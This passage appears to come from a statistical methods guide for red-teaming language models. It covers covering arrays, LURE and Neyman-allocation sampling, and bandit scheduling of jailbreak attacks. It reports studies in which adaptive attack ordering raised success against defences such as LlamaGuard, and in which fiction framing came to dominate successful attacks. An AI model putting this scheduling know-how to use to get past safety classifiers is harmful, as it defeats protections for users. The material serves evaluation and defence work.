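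However, those tests need not all use the same model. Suppose the evaluator has 2,880 runs and no preparation costs. They could make 30 runs in each of the array's 96 cells or 6 in each of the full grid's 480. If an attack–language pair has an ASR of 10% on every model, both plans have a 96% chance of finding it. If only one cell in the grid has that ASR, the chance of finding it is 19% with the array and 47% with the full grid. A covering array is therefore useful mainly when each new cell needs its own preparation.

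Suppose preparing a cell takes as much of the budget as 50 runs, as in the previous section. The evaluator can run the array once, or add further passes that shift every model number by one. With the whole budget of 24,000 runs, the chances of finding a single weak cell are:

| Passes | Cells | Runs per cell | ASR 1% | ASR 10% | ASR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 200 | 17% | 20% | 20% |
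| 2 | 192 | 75 | 21% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 288 | 33 | 17% | 58% | 60% |
| 4 | 384 | 12 | 9% | 57% | 80% |

These figures treat the runs as independent. Two or three passes would be reasonable when the strength of the weakness is unknown. A single pass gives each cell far more runs than are needed to detect an ASR of 10%.

### Finding the cause

A failure in one cell does not show which combination of factors caused it. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) describes larger designs called locating arrays, which can identify the responsible combination from the results alone. On a grid with three factors, follow-up runs are simpler. Suppose model 3 fails on the encoding attack in Thai. The evaluator can change the model, the language and the attack one at a time, which takes three new cells, or 87 runs at 29 runs per cell. If the failure persists only when the model changes,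 the combination of encoding and Thai is the likely cause. If the failure disappears in all three new cells, the weakness may be limited to the original cell.

### What reduced tests missed in M³-Test

The most detailed evidence on how such reduced test sets perform on learned systems comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about an image. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) ran a full grid and then checked what smaller sets of tests would have missed. They used 1,500 questions, five ways of degrading the image (such as blur) and five ways of altering the text (such as typing errors), each at four strengths. Each question therefore had 20 image-only tests, 20 text-only tests and 400 tests that combined an image change with a text change. Four models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters produced 2.6 million responses in total.

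Wan and Wang first selected the questions that a model answered correctly in the original form and in all 40 single-change tests. Qwen2.5-VL had 540 such questions, but it failed 28.7% of them under at least one combination of changes. Qwen3-VL had 658 and failed 25.8% of them. This problem is easy to miss in the average failure rate, because Qwen2.5-VL failed only about 0.5% of the combined tests on these questions and Qwen3-VL about 0.4%.

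Testing every pair of changes at maximum strength took 25 combinations and still missed many failures. Among the questions that also passed these tests, 14.1% failed elsewhere in the grid for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL.

They also built 64 pairwise covering arrays of 25 combinations each, treating the type and strength of each change as separate factors. The table compares these arrays with other ways of choosing 25 combinations, by the percentage of vulnerable questions each method found. A question is vulnerable if it passed every single-change test but failed at least one combination.

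| Method | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 46 | 40 | 43 | 44 |
| Pairwise array (average) | 51 | 55 | 53 | 57 |
| Strongest changes first | 61 | 68 | 65 | 68 |
| Order learned from other models | 66 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

The arrays beat random choice by only 6 to 15 points, and even the best of the 64 arrays found fewer vulnerable questions than testing the strongest changes first. The arrays covered weak changes as thoroughly as strong ones, so they used more tests where failures were rarer. Going by the averages, about 16% of the questions that passed every test in an array on Qwen2.5-VL, and 13% on Qwen3-VL, would still fail under some other combination. The learned order did best, but collecting the earlier results it relies on from scratch would have taken over 300,000 model calls, so it makes sense mainly when those results already exist.

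Random variation does not explain most of these failures. When Wan and Wang reran the failed combinations on the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while under 1% of matched passing tests failed. But the models always chose the most likely token, so a red-team test at a higher temperature would probably be less repeatable. The changes were accidental errors, not attacks, and a question counted as vulnerable if it failed at least one of 400 combinations. With three types of change on each side instead of five, the shares of questions counted as vulnerable fell to about 16% and 15%.

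Testing pairs of changes can predict average accuracy much better than it can predict which individual requests will fail. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested five image and language classifiers with one or two changes at a time and used the results to predict accuracy under three or four changes, with an aggregate error below 7%.

There is less evidence on safety tests. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested language models on unsafe requests and in-car navigation, using a search that builds new prompts from the most successful earlier ones. The search found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the comparison methods, which included combinatorial testing.

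### The choice of factors changes the guarantee

Wan and Wang's arrays needed only 25 combinations because they split each change into a type and a strength. If they had treated the 20 image changes as levels of one factor and the 20 text changes as levels of another, pairwise coverage would have required all 400 combinations. Both designs pair blur with typing errors, but the smaller one may do so at only one of the 16 combinations of strengths.

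A red-team evaluator can weaken the guarantee in the same way. Suppose the 12 attacks are all the combinations of four framings and three delivery methods. Treating framing and delivery as separate factors reduces the pairwise array from 96 cells to 40. The evaluator could truthfully report covering every pair of factor levels, even though 56 of the 96 attack–language pairs never ran. A report that claims pairwise coverage therefore needs to list its factors and levels.

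### Combinations that cannot run

Deleting impossible tests from a finished array can remove pairs that the evaluator still needs. In an example from *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, ten tests cover every pair of components on a set of computers, but two of the tests use Internet Explorer on operating systems that don't support it. Deleting those two also removes the only test of Linux with one of the network protocols. If the software is given the restriction before it builds the array, it covers every valid pair in nine tests.

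The same thing can happen on the constructed grid. Suppose one attack doesn't work in languages 0, 3 and 5. Its five remaining cells use only three of the five models, because languages 1 and 6 share a model, as do languages 2 and 7. The evaluator can move the cells for languages 6 and 7 to the two missing models. This loses no other pair, since every language–model pair appears at least twice in the original array. The result covers all the valid pairs in 93 cells.

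Larger grids with many restrictions need software. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* that finding the smallest pairwise array for on–off factors is easy without restrictions but NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden. No known method is fast on every large case of an NP-hard problem. An evaluator can usually accept an array a few cells larger than the minimum, provided the software checks that every valid pair is present.

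## Active testing: sampling unevenly and correcting for it

Fractional designs and covering arrays choose cells by a fixed rule. An evaluator who wants an average ASR can instead draw runs at random, with higher probabilities for those likely to be most informative. Some kinds of run would then appear too often and skew the plain average, so the evaluator weights each result to compensate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) developed this approach in *Active Testing* for measuring a model's accuracy when the correct answers, called labels, have to come from expensive human experts.

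Before each run, the evaluator needs a rough guess of the outcome, which comes from a surrogate such as a smaller model or the results of an earlier test. A good surrogate makes the estimate more precise than sampling evenly would, but a bad one can make it much less precise.

### Weighting each result

In the first section's example of a search for failures, 39% of the runs succeeded although the grid average was only 11.5%, because the evaluator concentrated on ten weak cells with an ASR of 80%. The other 470 cells had an ASR of 10%. Suppose the evaluator had picked out those ten cells before the test, based on results from an older model. The correct average is then easy to recover:

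| | Runs in full grid | Runs made | Sampling probability | Weight | Successes | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weak cells | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 1 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Other 470 cells | 470,000 | 14,000 | 3.0% | 33.6 | 1,400 | 47,000 |

Each weight is 1 divided by the sampling probability, so a success in the second group stands for itself and about 33 others that the evaluator would have seen in the full grid. The weighted successes add up to 55,000, and dividing by 480,000 gives 11.5%. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. With *N* possible runs, a sample *S*, outcomes *y* and sampling probabilities π, the estimate is

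$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

The formula works only if the evaluator knows every sampling probability and none of them is zero. An evaluator who chooses the next run on a hunch can't use it, because there is no probability to divide by.

### The LURE estimator

The sampling probabilities in that example stayed the same throughout. In active testing they usually change, because the evaluator draws items one at a time, never draws the same item twice, and may update the surrogate after each result. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this situation and named their method LURE, for "levelled unbiased risk estimator". If the evaluator draws *M* items from a pool of *N*, the estimate is

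$$\hat R_{\text{LURE}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m\,\ell_m,\qquad v_m = 1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{u_m}{q_m}-1\right)$$

Here ℓ_m is the loss on the *m*-th item drawn, a score for how badly the model did, and *q_m* is the probability of drawing that item at that step. In a red-team test, the loss is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, so the average loss is the ASR.

Before the *m*-th draw, *N* − *m* + 1 items remain, and even sampling would give each of them a probability of *u_m* = 1/(*N* − *m* + 1). The fraction inside the brackets is this even probability divided by the actual one. For an item with twice the even probability, the fraction is 0.5, and subtracting 1 gives a correction of −0.5. Under even sampling, the fraction is always 1, so the correction is 0 and every weight is exactly 1. The factor in front of the brackets makes corrections smaller for early draws than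 for late ones. It also shrinks all the corrections as the sample approaches the whole pool, because each result then represents fewer unseen items.

Suppose a human reader has time to read two of four stored responses. Only response A is a real success, so the true success rate is 25%. The surrogate gives A a 40% chance of being drawn first and the others 20% each. For the second draw, the evaluator rescales the probabilities of the three remaining responses so that they add up to 1.

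If A comes first, its weight is 1 + ⅔ × (1/1.6 − 1) = 0.75. If it comes second, its probability at that step is 0.5 and its weight is 1/(3 × 0.5) = 0.67. The estimate is half A's weight because the reader sees two responses.

| When the reader sees A | Probability | LURE estimate | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Second | 30% | 33.3% | 50% |
| Never | 30% | 0% | 0% |
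| **Average over many tests** | | **25%** | **35%** |

On average, the LURE estimate is correct, while the unweighted mean is 10 points too high. Drawing two responses with equal probability would also give the correct estimate on average, but with 2.3 times the variance.

### How often to sample each item

If the evaluator knew every loss in advance, the best plan would be to sample each response with probability proportional to its loss. Suppose four responses have harm scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2.5, and the evaluator draws them with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Dividing the drawn response's score by four times its probability always gives 2.5, so a single draw gives the exact average. This plan is impossible in practice because it requires already knowing the losses, but it shows what the surrogate should approximate.

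A surrogate usually predicts a probability of success, not a definite outcome. Kossen and colleagues sampled in proportion to the expected loss, which for a red-team run is its success probability, *p*. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, show that the variance leads to a different rule. The part of the variance that depends on the sampling probabilities is proportional to the sum of

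$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell_i^2]}{q_i}$$

over all the items, and the sum is smallest when *q* is proportional to the square root of the expected squared loss. When the loss is 0 or 1, squaring changes nothing, so the best *q* is proportional to √*p*.

Suppose half the cells have an ASR of 1% and half have 25%. Sampling in proportion to *p* puts 25 times as many runs in the 25% cells, but for outcomes of 0 or 1 the variance is exactly the same as under even sampling, so the evaluator gains nothing from the predicted ASRs. Sampling in proportion to √*p* puts five times as many runs there and reduces the variance by 35%.

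### Groups and Neyman allocation

With independent random draws, the number of runs that land in each kind of cell varies by chance, and this adds error. Stratified sampling avoids that error by dividing the items into groups, or strata, and fixing the number of runs in each. The evaluator samples evenly within a group, averages the results, and then weights each group's average by the group's size. The variance of the overall estimate is approximately

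$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_h \frac{N_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{n_h}$$

where group *h* has *N_h* items and *n_h* runs, and σ_h is the standard deviation of outcomes within it. For a fixed total number of runs, the variance is smallest when

$$n_h \propto N_h\,\sigma_h$$

This rule is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934. For yes-or-no outcomes, σ is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest at an ASR of 50%. Groups where attacks always succeed or always fail need the fewest runs.

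Take three groups of equal size with ASRs of 1%, 10% and 50%:

| ASR | σ | Share of runs under Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.099 | 11% |
| 10% | 0.300 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.500 | 56% |

With *n* runs in total, the variance is 0.117/*n* for equal shares and 0.090/*n* for Neyman shares, so the evaluator could use Neyman shares to get the same precision with 23% fewer runs.

Neyman allocation helps more when the groups' standard deviations differ more. With ASRs of 20%, 50% and 80%, the standard deviations are so similar that it reduces the variance by only 1% compared with an even spread. If 90% of the cells have an ASR of 1% and the other 10% have 50%, it reduces the variance by 43%. The method is most useful for well-defended models, where attacks nearly always fail in most cells and often work in a few.

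When runs in different groups use different amounts of compute, the rule becomes

$$n_h \propto \frac{N_h\,\sigma_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

where *c_h* is the cost of one run. If runs in the 50% group cost nine times as much as the others, the group's share of the runs falls from 56% to 29%, though it still uses 79% of the compute.

The evaluator has to estimate the standard deviations from pilot runs, which is risky when the pilot is small. Suppose each of the three groups gets 20 pilot runs. In the group with an ASR of 10%, there is a 12% chance that all 20 attacks fail. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula gives that group no more runs. The evaluator would report an ASR of 0% for the group, which makes the overall average 3.3 points too low.

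Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (*TS-Neyman*, 2026) found that using estimates from sparse pilots in this way could increase the error more than tenfold. Their alternative repeatedly draws a plausible standard deviation for each group, using a wider range for groups with few results so far. It then assigns the next run to the group where that run would reduce the variance most if the drawn values were correct. A group with a few unlucky results therefore still gets more runs. On a data set of online comments, the method's error was 7% to 14% lower than with equal shares and within about 8% of the error achievable with perfect knowledge of the standard deviations.

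Neyman allocation is best only for estimating an average. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that, in tests that decide whether to accept a change to a model, Neyman allocation may only rarely sample the prompts that limit how quickly the test can reach a decision. Neyman allocation also works poorly for judging individual cells, since a cell in the safest group may get too few runs to support any claim about it.

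### Results on language model benchmarks

Earlier work on active testing often retrained the surrogate as new labels came in, which takes a lot of compute with large models. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues instead used a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt as a fixed surrogate (*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, 2025). They evaluated Llama 2 models on four text-classification tasks, including sentiment and hate speech, with up to 400 labels. Across tasks, models and label budgets, LURE reduced the squared error of the estimated loss by a median of 32% compared with even sampling.

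The surrogate could be much smaller than the model under test. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 worked well as a surrogate for the 70-billion-parameter version, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, from another model family, also worked. The evaluator did not need the larger model's answers to decide which items to label.

The method failed in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter model served as both surrogate and target on movie reviews. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest losses had the wrong label. The surrogate had confidently predicted the correct answers, so these reviews had low sampling probabilities and large weights. Removing the 136 reviews with the highest losses, two-thirds of them mislabelled, solved the problem. In a red-team test, a false alarm from the judge in a cell that the evaluator rarely samples can have the same effect. A person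 should therefore check the results with the largest weights.

They also tried to estimate the size of the LURE estimate's error from a single test. Their 95% intervals for that size contained the true value 88% of the time, rising to about 94% in most cases once the test had at least 100 labels. These are not intervals for the model's loss itself. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues point out that the method has no theoretical guarantee, because it resamples the weighted results as if they were independent, which they are not. They derive intervals for the loss that become accurate as the number of labels grows, but even these can be unreliable. On one image-classification task with 500 labels, LURE's 90% intervals contained the true loss only 68% of the time. The intervals from their own method, which also uses easily obtained predictions for the unlabelled items, contained it about 90% of the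 time.

Classification is an easier setting than red-teaming because the answer is a single word. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that write longer answers to academic and visual questions in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. They first adapted LURE by sampling more often where the surrogate was uncertain about its next token. This did no better than even sampling on any of the four benchmarks. One reason is that next-token uncertainty can be high simply because the same answer can be phrased in several ways. Measuring uncertainty about the answer's meaning did not help either. When the surrogate was confident about a question that was hard for the target, that question got a low sampling probability and a huge weight, and a few such questions dominated the estimate.

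They had more success with groups. A small surrogate answers each question ten times, and the method measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Questions with no disagreement form one group, and the rest form four groups of equal size. The number of labels in each group is then

$$m_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}+0.75\right)$$

where *p_h* is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. This is approximate Neyman allocation, with the surrogate's consistency standing in for the unknown success rate of the target. With 70 labels, it reduced the squared error by up to 28% compared with even sampling. Across the four benchmarks, it needed between 15% and 28% fewer labels for the same precision, an average saving of 22.9%.

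On one benchmark, Liu and colleagues separated the effect of grouping from the effect of allocation:

| Labels per group | Squared error, relative to even sampling |
|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9% |
| In proportion to size | 91.4% |
| Approximate Neyman | 83.7% |
| Exact Neyman (needs the true standard deviations) | 82.8% |

Grouping alone gave about half of the improvement, and the approximate rule came close to the best possible allocation for those groups. The added 0.75 limits how unevenly the rule samples. Because the square root is never more than 0.5, no group can have more than 1.67 times the sampling rate of another. For the three groups with ASRs of 1%, 10% and 50%, this rule would give shares of 27%, 33% and 40% and reduce the variance by 11% instead of 23%.

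Software can grade all of these benchmarks against an answer key. Liu and colleagues consider open-ended responses harder to evaluate, because grading errors can hide the improvement in sampling. Judging whether a jailbreak succeeded involves grading open-ended responses, so it has the same problem.

### A surrogate that misses the weak cells

The worst case for a red-team evaluator is a surrogate that gives vulnerable cells a tiny sampling probability. In the earlier example, ten cells have an ASR of 80% and the other 470 have 10%. Even sampling would put 500 of the 24,000 runs in the ten weak cells. If the surrogate rated those cells as so safe that the evaluator could expect only half a run across all ten, a single successful attack there would have a weight of 1,000 and add about 4 percentage points to the estimate.

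| Successes seen in the ten weak cells | Probability | Estimated grid average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | about 9.8% |
| 1 | 27% | about 14.0% |
| 2 or more | 6% | 18% or more |

The true average is 11.5%. The estimates average out to this over many tests, but no single test is likely to come close. Two-thirds of tests would give about 9.8%, with a 95% margin of error of only 0.4 points, because none of the weak cells would show up in the results. An evaluator who knew only that the method was unbiased could easily trust the 9.8% estimate.

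Such surrogates occur in practice. Kossen and colleagues used an image classifier's own uncertainty to choose its test items. The classifier was sometimes confidently wrong, so the predicted loss on some of its worst mistakes was too low by orders of magnitude. On one data set, this method did worse than even sampling. Surrogates that differed from the classifier worked better, even when they were no more accurate, because they made different mistakes. With surrogates made of several networks, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as even sampling on the easier image sets and about half as many on a harder one.

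The usual remedy is a probability floor, which guarantees every item some minimum chance of selection. The evaluator mixes the surrogate's probabilities with even sampling:

$$q_i = (1-\varepsilon)\,q_i^{\text{surrogate}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{N}$$

With ε = 0.1, 10% of the runs ignore the surrogate. On the constructed grid that is 2,400 runs, or five per cell. The ten weak cells therefore get about 50 runs, and the weight of a success there falls from 1,000 to about 10. The standard error of the grid average falls from 2.6 points to 0.3. Sampling evenly would give 0.2, so the bad surrogate still increases the error, but by far less.

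When the surrogate is good, the floor raises the variance only slightly, so an evaluator has little reason to leave it out. In a stratified design, a 10% floor leaves every group with at least 90% of its intended runs, so the variance can rise by at most 11%. For the three groups with ASRs of 1%, 10% and 50%, it rises by 0.5%.

Setting the floor on selection probability to zero is worse than setting it low. Farquhar and colleagues show that if some items can never be selected, the estimate is too low on average by exactly what those items contribute to the true value. Excluding the ten weak cells would lower the estimate by 1.7 points on average, and more testing of the other cells would not correct this.

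### Applications to attack success

No published study appears to have used LURE or Neyman allocation to estimate an attack success rate. The savings of 32% and 22.9% come from benchmarks that measure how well models answer questions or classify text, so they are only a rough guide to red-teaming. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) stratified its attack prompts by type of harm, with 200 prompts per type of attack, and sampled each harm category in proportion to its size. This makes the sample representative of the whole set, but it does not direct more runs to the categories that vary most.

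The closest application samples unevenly among a model's possible responses to a single request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed why this could be useful in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no attack applied, to five fairly small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. Measuring the probability of such rare responses directly takes a great many runs.

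Angell and colleagues therefore altered the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each response by

$$\frac{\text{probability under the original model}}{\text{probability under the altered model}}$$

A response that the altered model produces 100 times as often as the original does counts for one-hundredth as much. The estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match those from direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method can also mix the original model's token probabilities into the altered model's. Like a probability floor, this ensures that every response the original could give remains possible.

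This saving is much larger than those from Neyman allocation because the events are much rarer. However, the evaluator needs access to the model's activations and token probabilities, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model instead of building an altered one. They periodically shift the budget towards partly written responses that seem more likely to become harmful. Both methods could make the estimate for one request in one cell more precise, but neither determines how to divide runs among cells.

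### Uneven sampling on the constructed grid

On the constructed grid, the evaluator could build a surrogate from the 1,440-run pilot, using its estimated main effects and any results from older models to roughly predict the result in each cell. The evaluator could also run all the attacks on a smaller model first, but this might save nothing if someone has to judge those responses as carefully as the real ones. A quick keyword check for refusals may be accurate enough, because mistakes in the surrogate affect only the precision of the final estimate.

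Suppose the predictions put 300 cells near an ASR of 2%, 120 near 15% and 60 near 50%. After the pilot, 22,560 runs remain. The evaluator spreads 10% of them evenly as a floor and divides the rest by Neyman allocation:

| Predicted ASR | Cells | Runs per cell, even spread | Runs per cell, Neyman with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 300 | 47 | 29 |
| 15% | 120 | 47 | 68 |
| 50% | 60 | 47 | 93 |

If the predictions are right, the variance of the grid average falls by 24%, but this lowers the standard error only from 0.18 to 0.16 points. The improvement is even smaller for claims about new requests, because the error from testing only 100 requests is about 1 point even if the correlation between runs of the same request is only 0.1. Sampling cells unevenly does not reduce that error.

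An evaluator with 24,000 automated runs may therefore prefer the simplicity of an even spread. The case for uneven sampling is stronger when each result takes a lot of work, for example when a person has to read every response and the budget covers only a few hundred. A 20% saving is then worth having, and sampling error is a larger part of the total error.

An evaluator who samples unevenly should save the sampling probability with every run and publish it with the results. Anyone can then recompute the average or use the same runs to estimate a different one, such as an average weighted by how many people use each language.

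## Moving the budget towards failures as results arrive

Active testing samples unevenly to make an average more precise. An evaluator who wants to find failures has a different reason to sample unevenly, because the useful runs are mostly the ones where the attack succeeds. The evaluator doesn't know at the start which cells will produce those runs, so adaptive allocation uses each result to decide which cell to test next.

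Suppose the attack in one cell has succeeded in three of five runs, and the attack in another has failed in its only run. Running the first cell again, called exploitation, will probably produce more successes. Running the second again, called exploration, might reveal a weakness that one unlucky run missed. Statisticians call this choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

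### Thompson sampling, three rounds by hand

Thompson sampling is a common way to balance the two. For each cell, the evaluator keeps a Beta distribution, described earlier, that shows how likely each possible ASR is given the results so far. A cell with no results starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every ASR as equally likely. Each successful attack adds 1 to the first number, and each unsuccessful attack adds 1 to the second. Before every run, software draws one random value from each cell's distribution, and the evaluator runs the cell with the highest draw.

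Here are three rounds with three cells and invented draws:

| Round | Draw for A | Draw for B | Draw for C | Cell run | Result | Updated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.31 | B | Failure | B: Beta(1, 2) |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.55 | A | Success | A: Beta(2, 1) |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.82 | C | Failure | C: Beta(1, 2) |

The mean of a Beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of both, so A now has an estimated ASR of 67%, and B and C have 33% each. In round 4, A has a 73% chance of getting the highest draw, and B and C have 13% each. Cells where an attack has failed once still get some runs, but their share shrinks if attacks there keep failing.

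Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods explore without random draws. They give each cell an optimistic estimate, equal to its success rate plus a bonus that is larger for cells with fewer runs, and run the cell with the highest estimate. *RedTWIZ* (2025), which describes a team's entry in a red-teaming competition with a limited number of interactions, compared a UCB planner with one that cycled through the attack strategies.

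### Dropping cells in stages

Elimination methods are simpler to run, because the evaluator makes decisions only between batches. In successive halving, every cell gets a few runs, the evaluator drops the half with the fewest successes, and the survivors get twice as many runs in the next stage. Five equal stages use the constructed budget exactly:

| Stage | Cells | Runs per cell | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
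| 1 | 480 | 10 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 240 | 20 | 4,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 40 | 4,800 |
| 4 | 60 | 80 | 4,800 |
| 5 | 30 | 160 | 4,800 |

The last 30 cells end up with 310 runs each, compared with 50 under an even spread. The main danger is dropping a vulnerable cell early. If one cell has an ASR of 30% and the rest have 10%, the first stage has about a 7.5% chance of eliminating the vulnerable cell, which then gets no more runs.

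### Thirty attacks and a stale ranking

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* tested adaptive allocation on a fixed library of 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues had reproduced. The researchers first measured each attack's ASR on 50 requests. They then tried to get the model to comply with 100 other requests, making at most five attempts at each and stopping at the first success. They tested three models, and repeated the test on GPT-5.2 with three added defences: one that reconstructs the intent behind a prompt, one that checks whether the model responds consistently to altered copies of the prompt, and LlamaGuard, a safety classifier.

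They compared four ways of ordering the attacks. The first always used the order of past ASRs. The second was Thompson sampling, with the past ASRs weighted as five earlier runs. In the third, GPT-4o ranked the attacks for each request using the past ASRs and descriptions of the attacks and the target. The fourth adjusted GPT-4o's ranking using results from earlier requests. The table shows success within five attempts on GPT-5.2.

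| Defence | Past order | Thompson sampling | GPT-4o ranking | GPT-4o ranking with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 77.0% | 77.6% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Intent reconstruction | 62.0% | 62.2% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Consistency check | 51.0% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| LlamaGuard | 19.0% | 25.4% | 28.0% | 34.6% |

With no added defence, trying attacks in order of their past record was hard to beat. It reached 99% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 90% on Gemma-4-26B, where Thompson sampling did slightly worse because it used some of its attempts to explore inferior attacks. Adding LlamaGuard changed which attacks worked. The attack with the best past record fell out of the top ten, and the one previously ranked seventh became the best.

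An evaluator who used only the past order would have concluded that LlamaGuard cut the attack success rate from 77% to 19%. Part of that fall came from trying the wrong attacks first, since attacks tried in a better order still succeeded on 34.6% of the requests. Even this figure may understate the risk from an attacker who tries all 30 attacks.

The gap between 19% and 34.6% is unlikely to be due to chance on 100 requests. The gap between 28% and 34.6%, which measures what feedback added to GPT-4o's ranking, is less certain. Thompson sampling made only about 440 attempts under LlamaGuard, or 15 per attack, so it had little to learn from. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which uses a bandit to choose between attack styles, similarly found that its method beat a competing one only when the budget allowed enough exploration.

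Feedback helped more when the evaluator had no past results. On GPT-5.2 with no added defence, testing in random order succeeded on 19% of requests within five attempts, while Thompson sampling starting from equal estimates succeeded on 64%.

Adaptive results also depend on the order of the requests, because early successes and failures determine which attacks are tried later. When the researchers repeated each adaptive test with five request orders, success within five attempts varied by 2 to 8 points under Thompson sampling, depending on the model and defence, and by 0 to 2 points under the GPT-4o ranking with feedback. Some of the variation under Thompson sampling may come from its random draws. An evaluator should randomise the request order and, if the budget allows, repeat the test with several orders and report the range.

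### Many successes, fewer kinds of failure

An adaptive search can produce many successes that all exploit the same weakness. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this loss of diversity in a model trained to write attacks. The attacking model was rewarded only for success, and the defending model was also trained to refuse the attacks that worked. Tava measured diversity by converting the attacks on each request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and averaging the distances between those lists.

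After 24 updates, the attacker's diversity had fallen to 61–63% of its original level in the three training runs, although it first rose by 41% in one run and 66% in another. Its first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose from 0–4% to 58–85%. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals accounted for 14% of successes early in training and 63% at the end.

Longer attacks tend to score as more alike, which accounts for some of the measured loss. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the retained diversity to between 68% and 72%. Tava tested only one training procedure, on 26 requests, so the results don't show whether the success-only reward caused the narrowing. An evaluator who allocates runs among fixed attacks isn't training a new attacker, but has the same incentive to repeat what works.

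The amount of exploration affects how far a search narrows. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a form of Thompson sampling to combine about 50,000 harmful requests with 13,000 published tactics. They compared a cautious setting that explored widely and an aggressive one that exploited early successes with random selection, giving each 10,000 trials. Against Llama-3-70B, they found:

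| | Random | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among the successes | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Average similarity of successful attacks | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

The aggressive setting had nearly three times as many successes as the cautious one but covered fewer different requests. The cautious setting may be more useful to a developer who wants to know what to fix. Both settings blocked any combination that had already succeeded, so the search had to find new ones.

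Any adaptive search will also send more runs to cells where the judge wrongly reports a successful attack, so a person should read some of the early successes before much of the budget goes to those cells.

Keeping an archive with one attack per cell also preserves variety. The MAP-Elites method repeatedly alters a stored attack, tests the result, and stores it if it is more successful than the current entry in its cell. A very successful attack in one cell therefore can't displace a moderately successful one in another. *EvoFlint* (2026) keeps such an archive of conversational attacks and argues that red-teaming should produce a map of how a model fails, not a list of isolated successes. Its archive held 39 strategies after five generations, and its average ASR across four models was 72.1%, compared with 44.0% for the strongest competing system.

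Filling most of an archive does not rule out a serious weakness in the rest. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) simulated searching a grid of 576 cells and repairing each cell visited. After the search had visited 96% of the cells, the worst remaining weakness was still 62% as severe as the worst one at the start. *T-MAP* (2026), which uses an archive to test AI agents, cautions that the number of filled cells is not a definitive measure of diversity.

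### Why the success rates are biased

As in the first section's search for failures, the share of successes among adaptively chosen runs usually overstates the grid average. Each cell's success rate is also biased. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) shows this with two options and three runs. The evaluator runs each option once, then runs the one with the better result again, choosing the first option if they tie.

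Suppose cell A has a true ASR of 60% and cell B has 20%, so the grid average is 40%. The last three columns give the average measured rate in each case, allowing for both possible outcomes of the third run.

| First two results | Probability | Third run | Rate for A | Rate for B | Rate over all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 12% | A | 80% | 100% | 87% |
| Only A succeeds | 48% | A | 80% | 0% | 53% |
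| Neither succeeds | 32% | A | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Only B succeeds | 8% | B | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| **Average over many tests** | | | **57.6%** | **16.8%** | **45.6%** |

The rate over all three runs is 5.6 points above the grid average, while the measured rate for each cell is too low. If A starts with a success, it gets a second run, which on average pulls its measured rate back towards 60%. If A fails while B succeeds, A gets no more runs and its measured rate stays at 0%. Nie and colleagues prove that common bandit methods, including Thompson sampling and UCB methods, produce this downward bias when a given cell's rate is measured after a fixed total number of runs.

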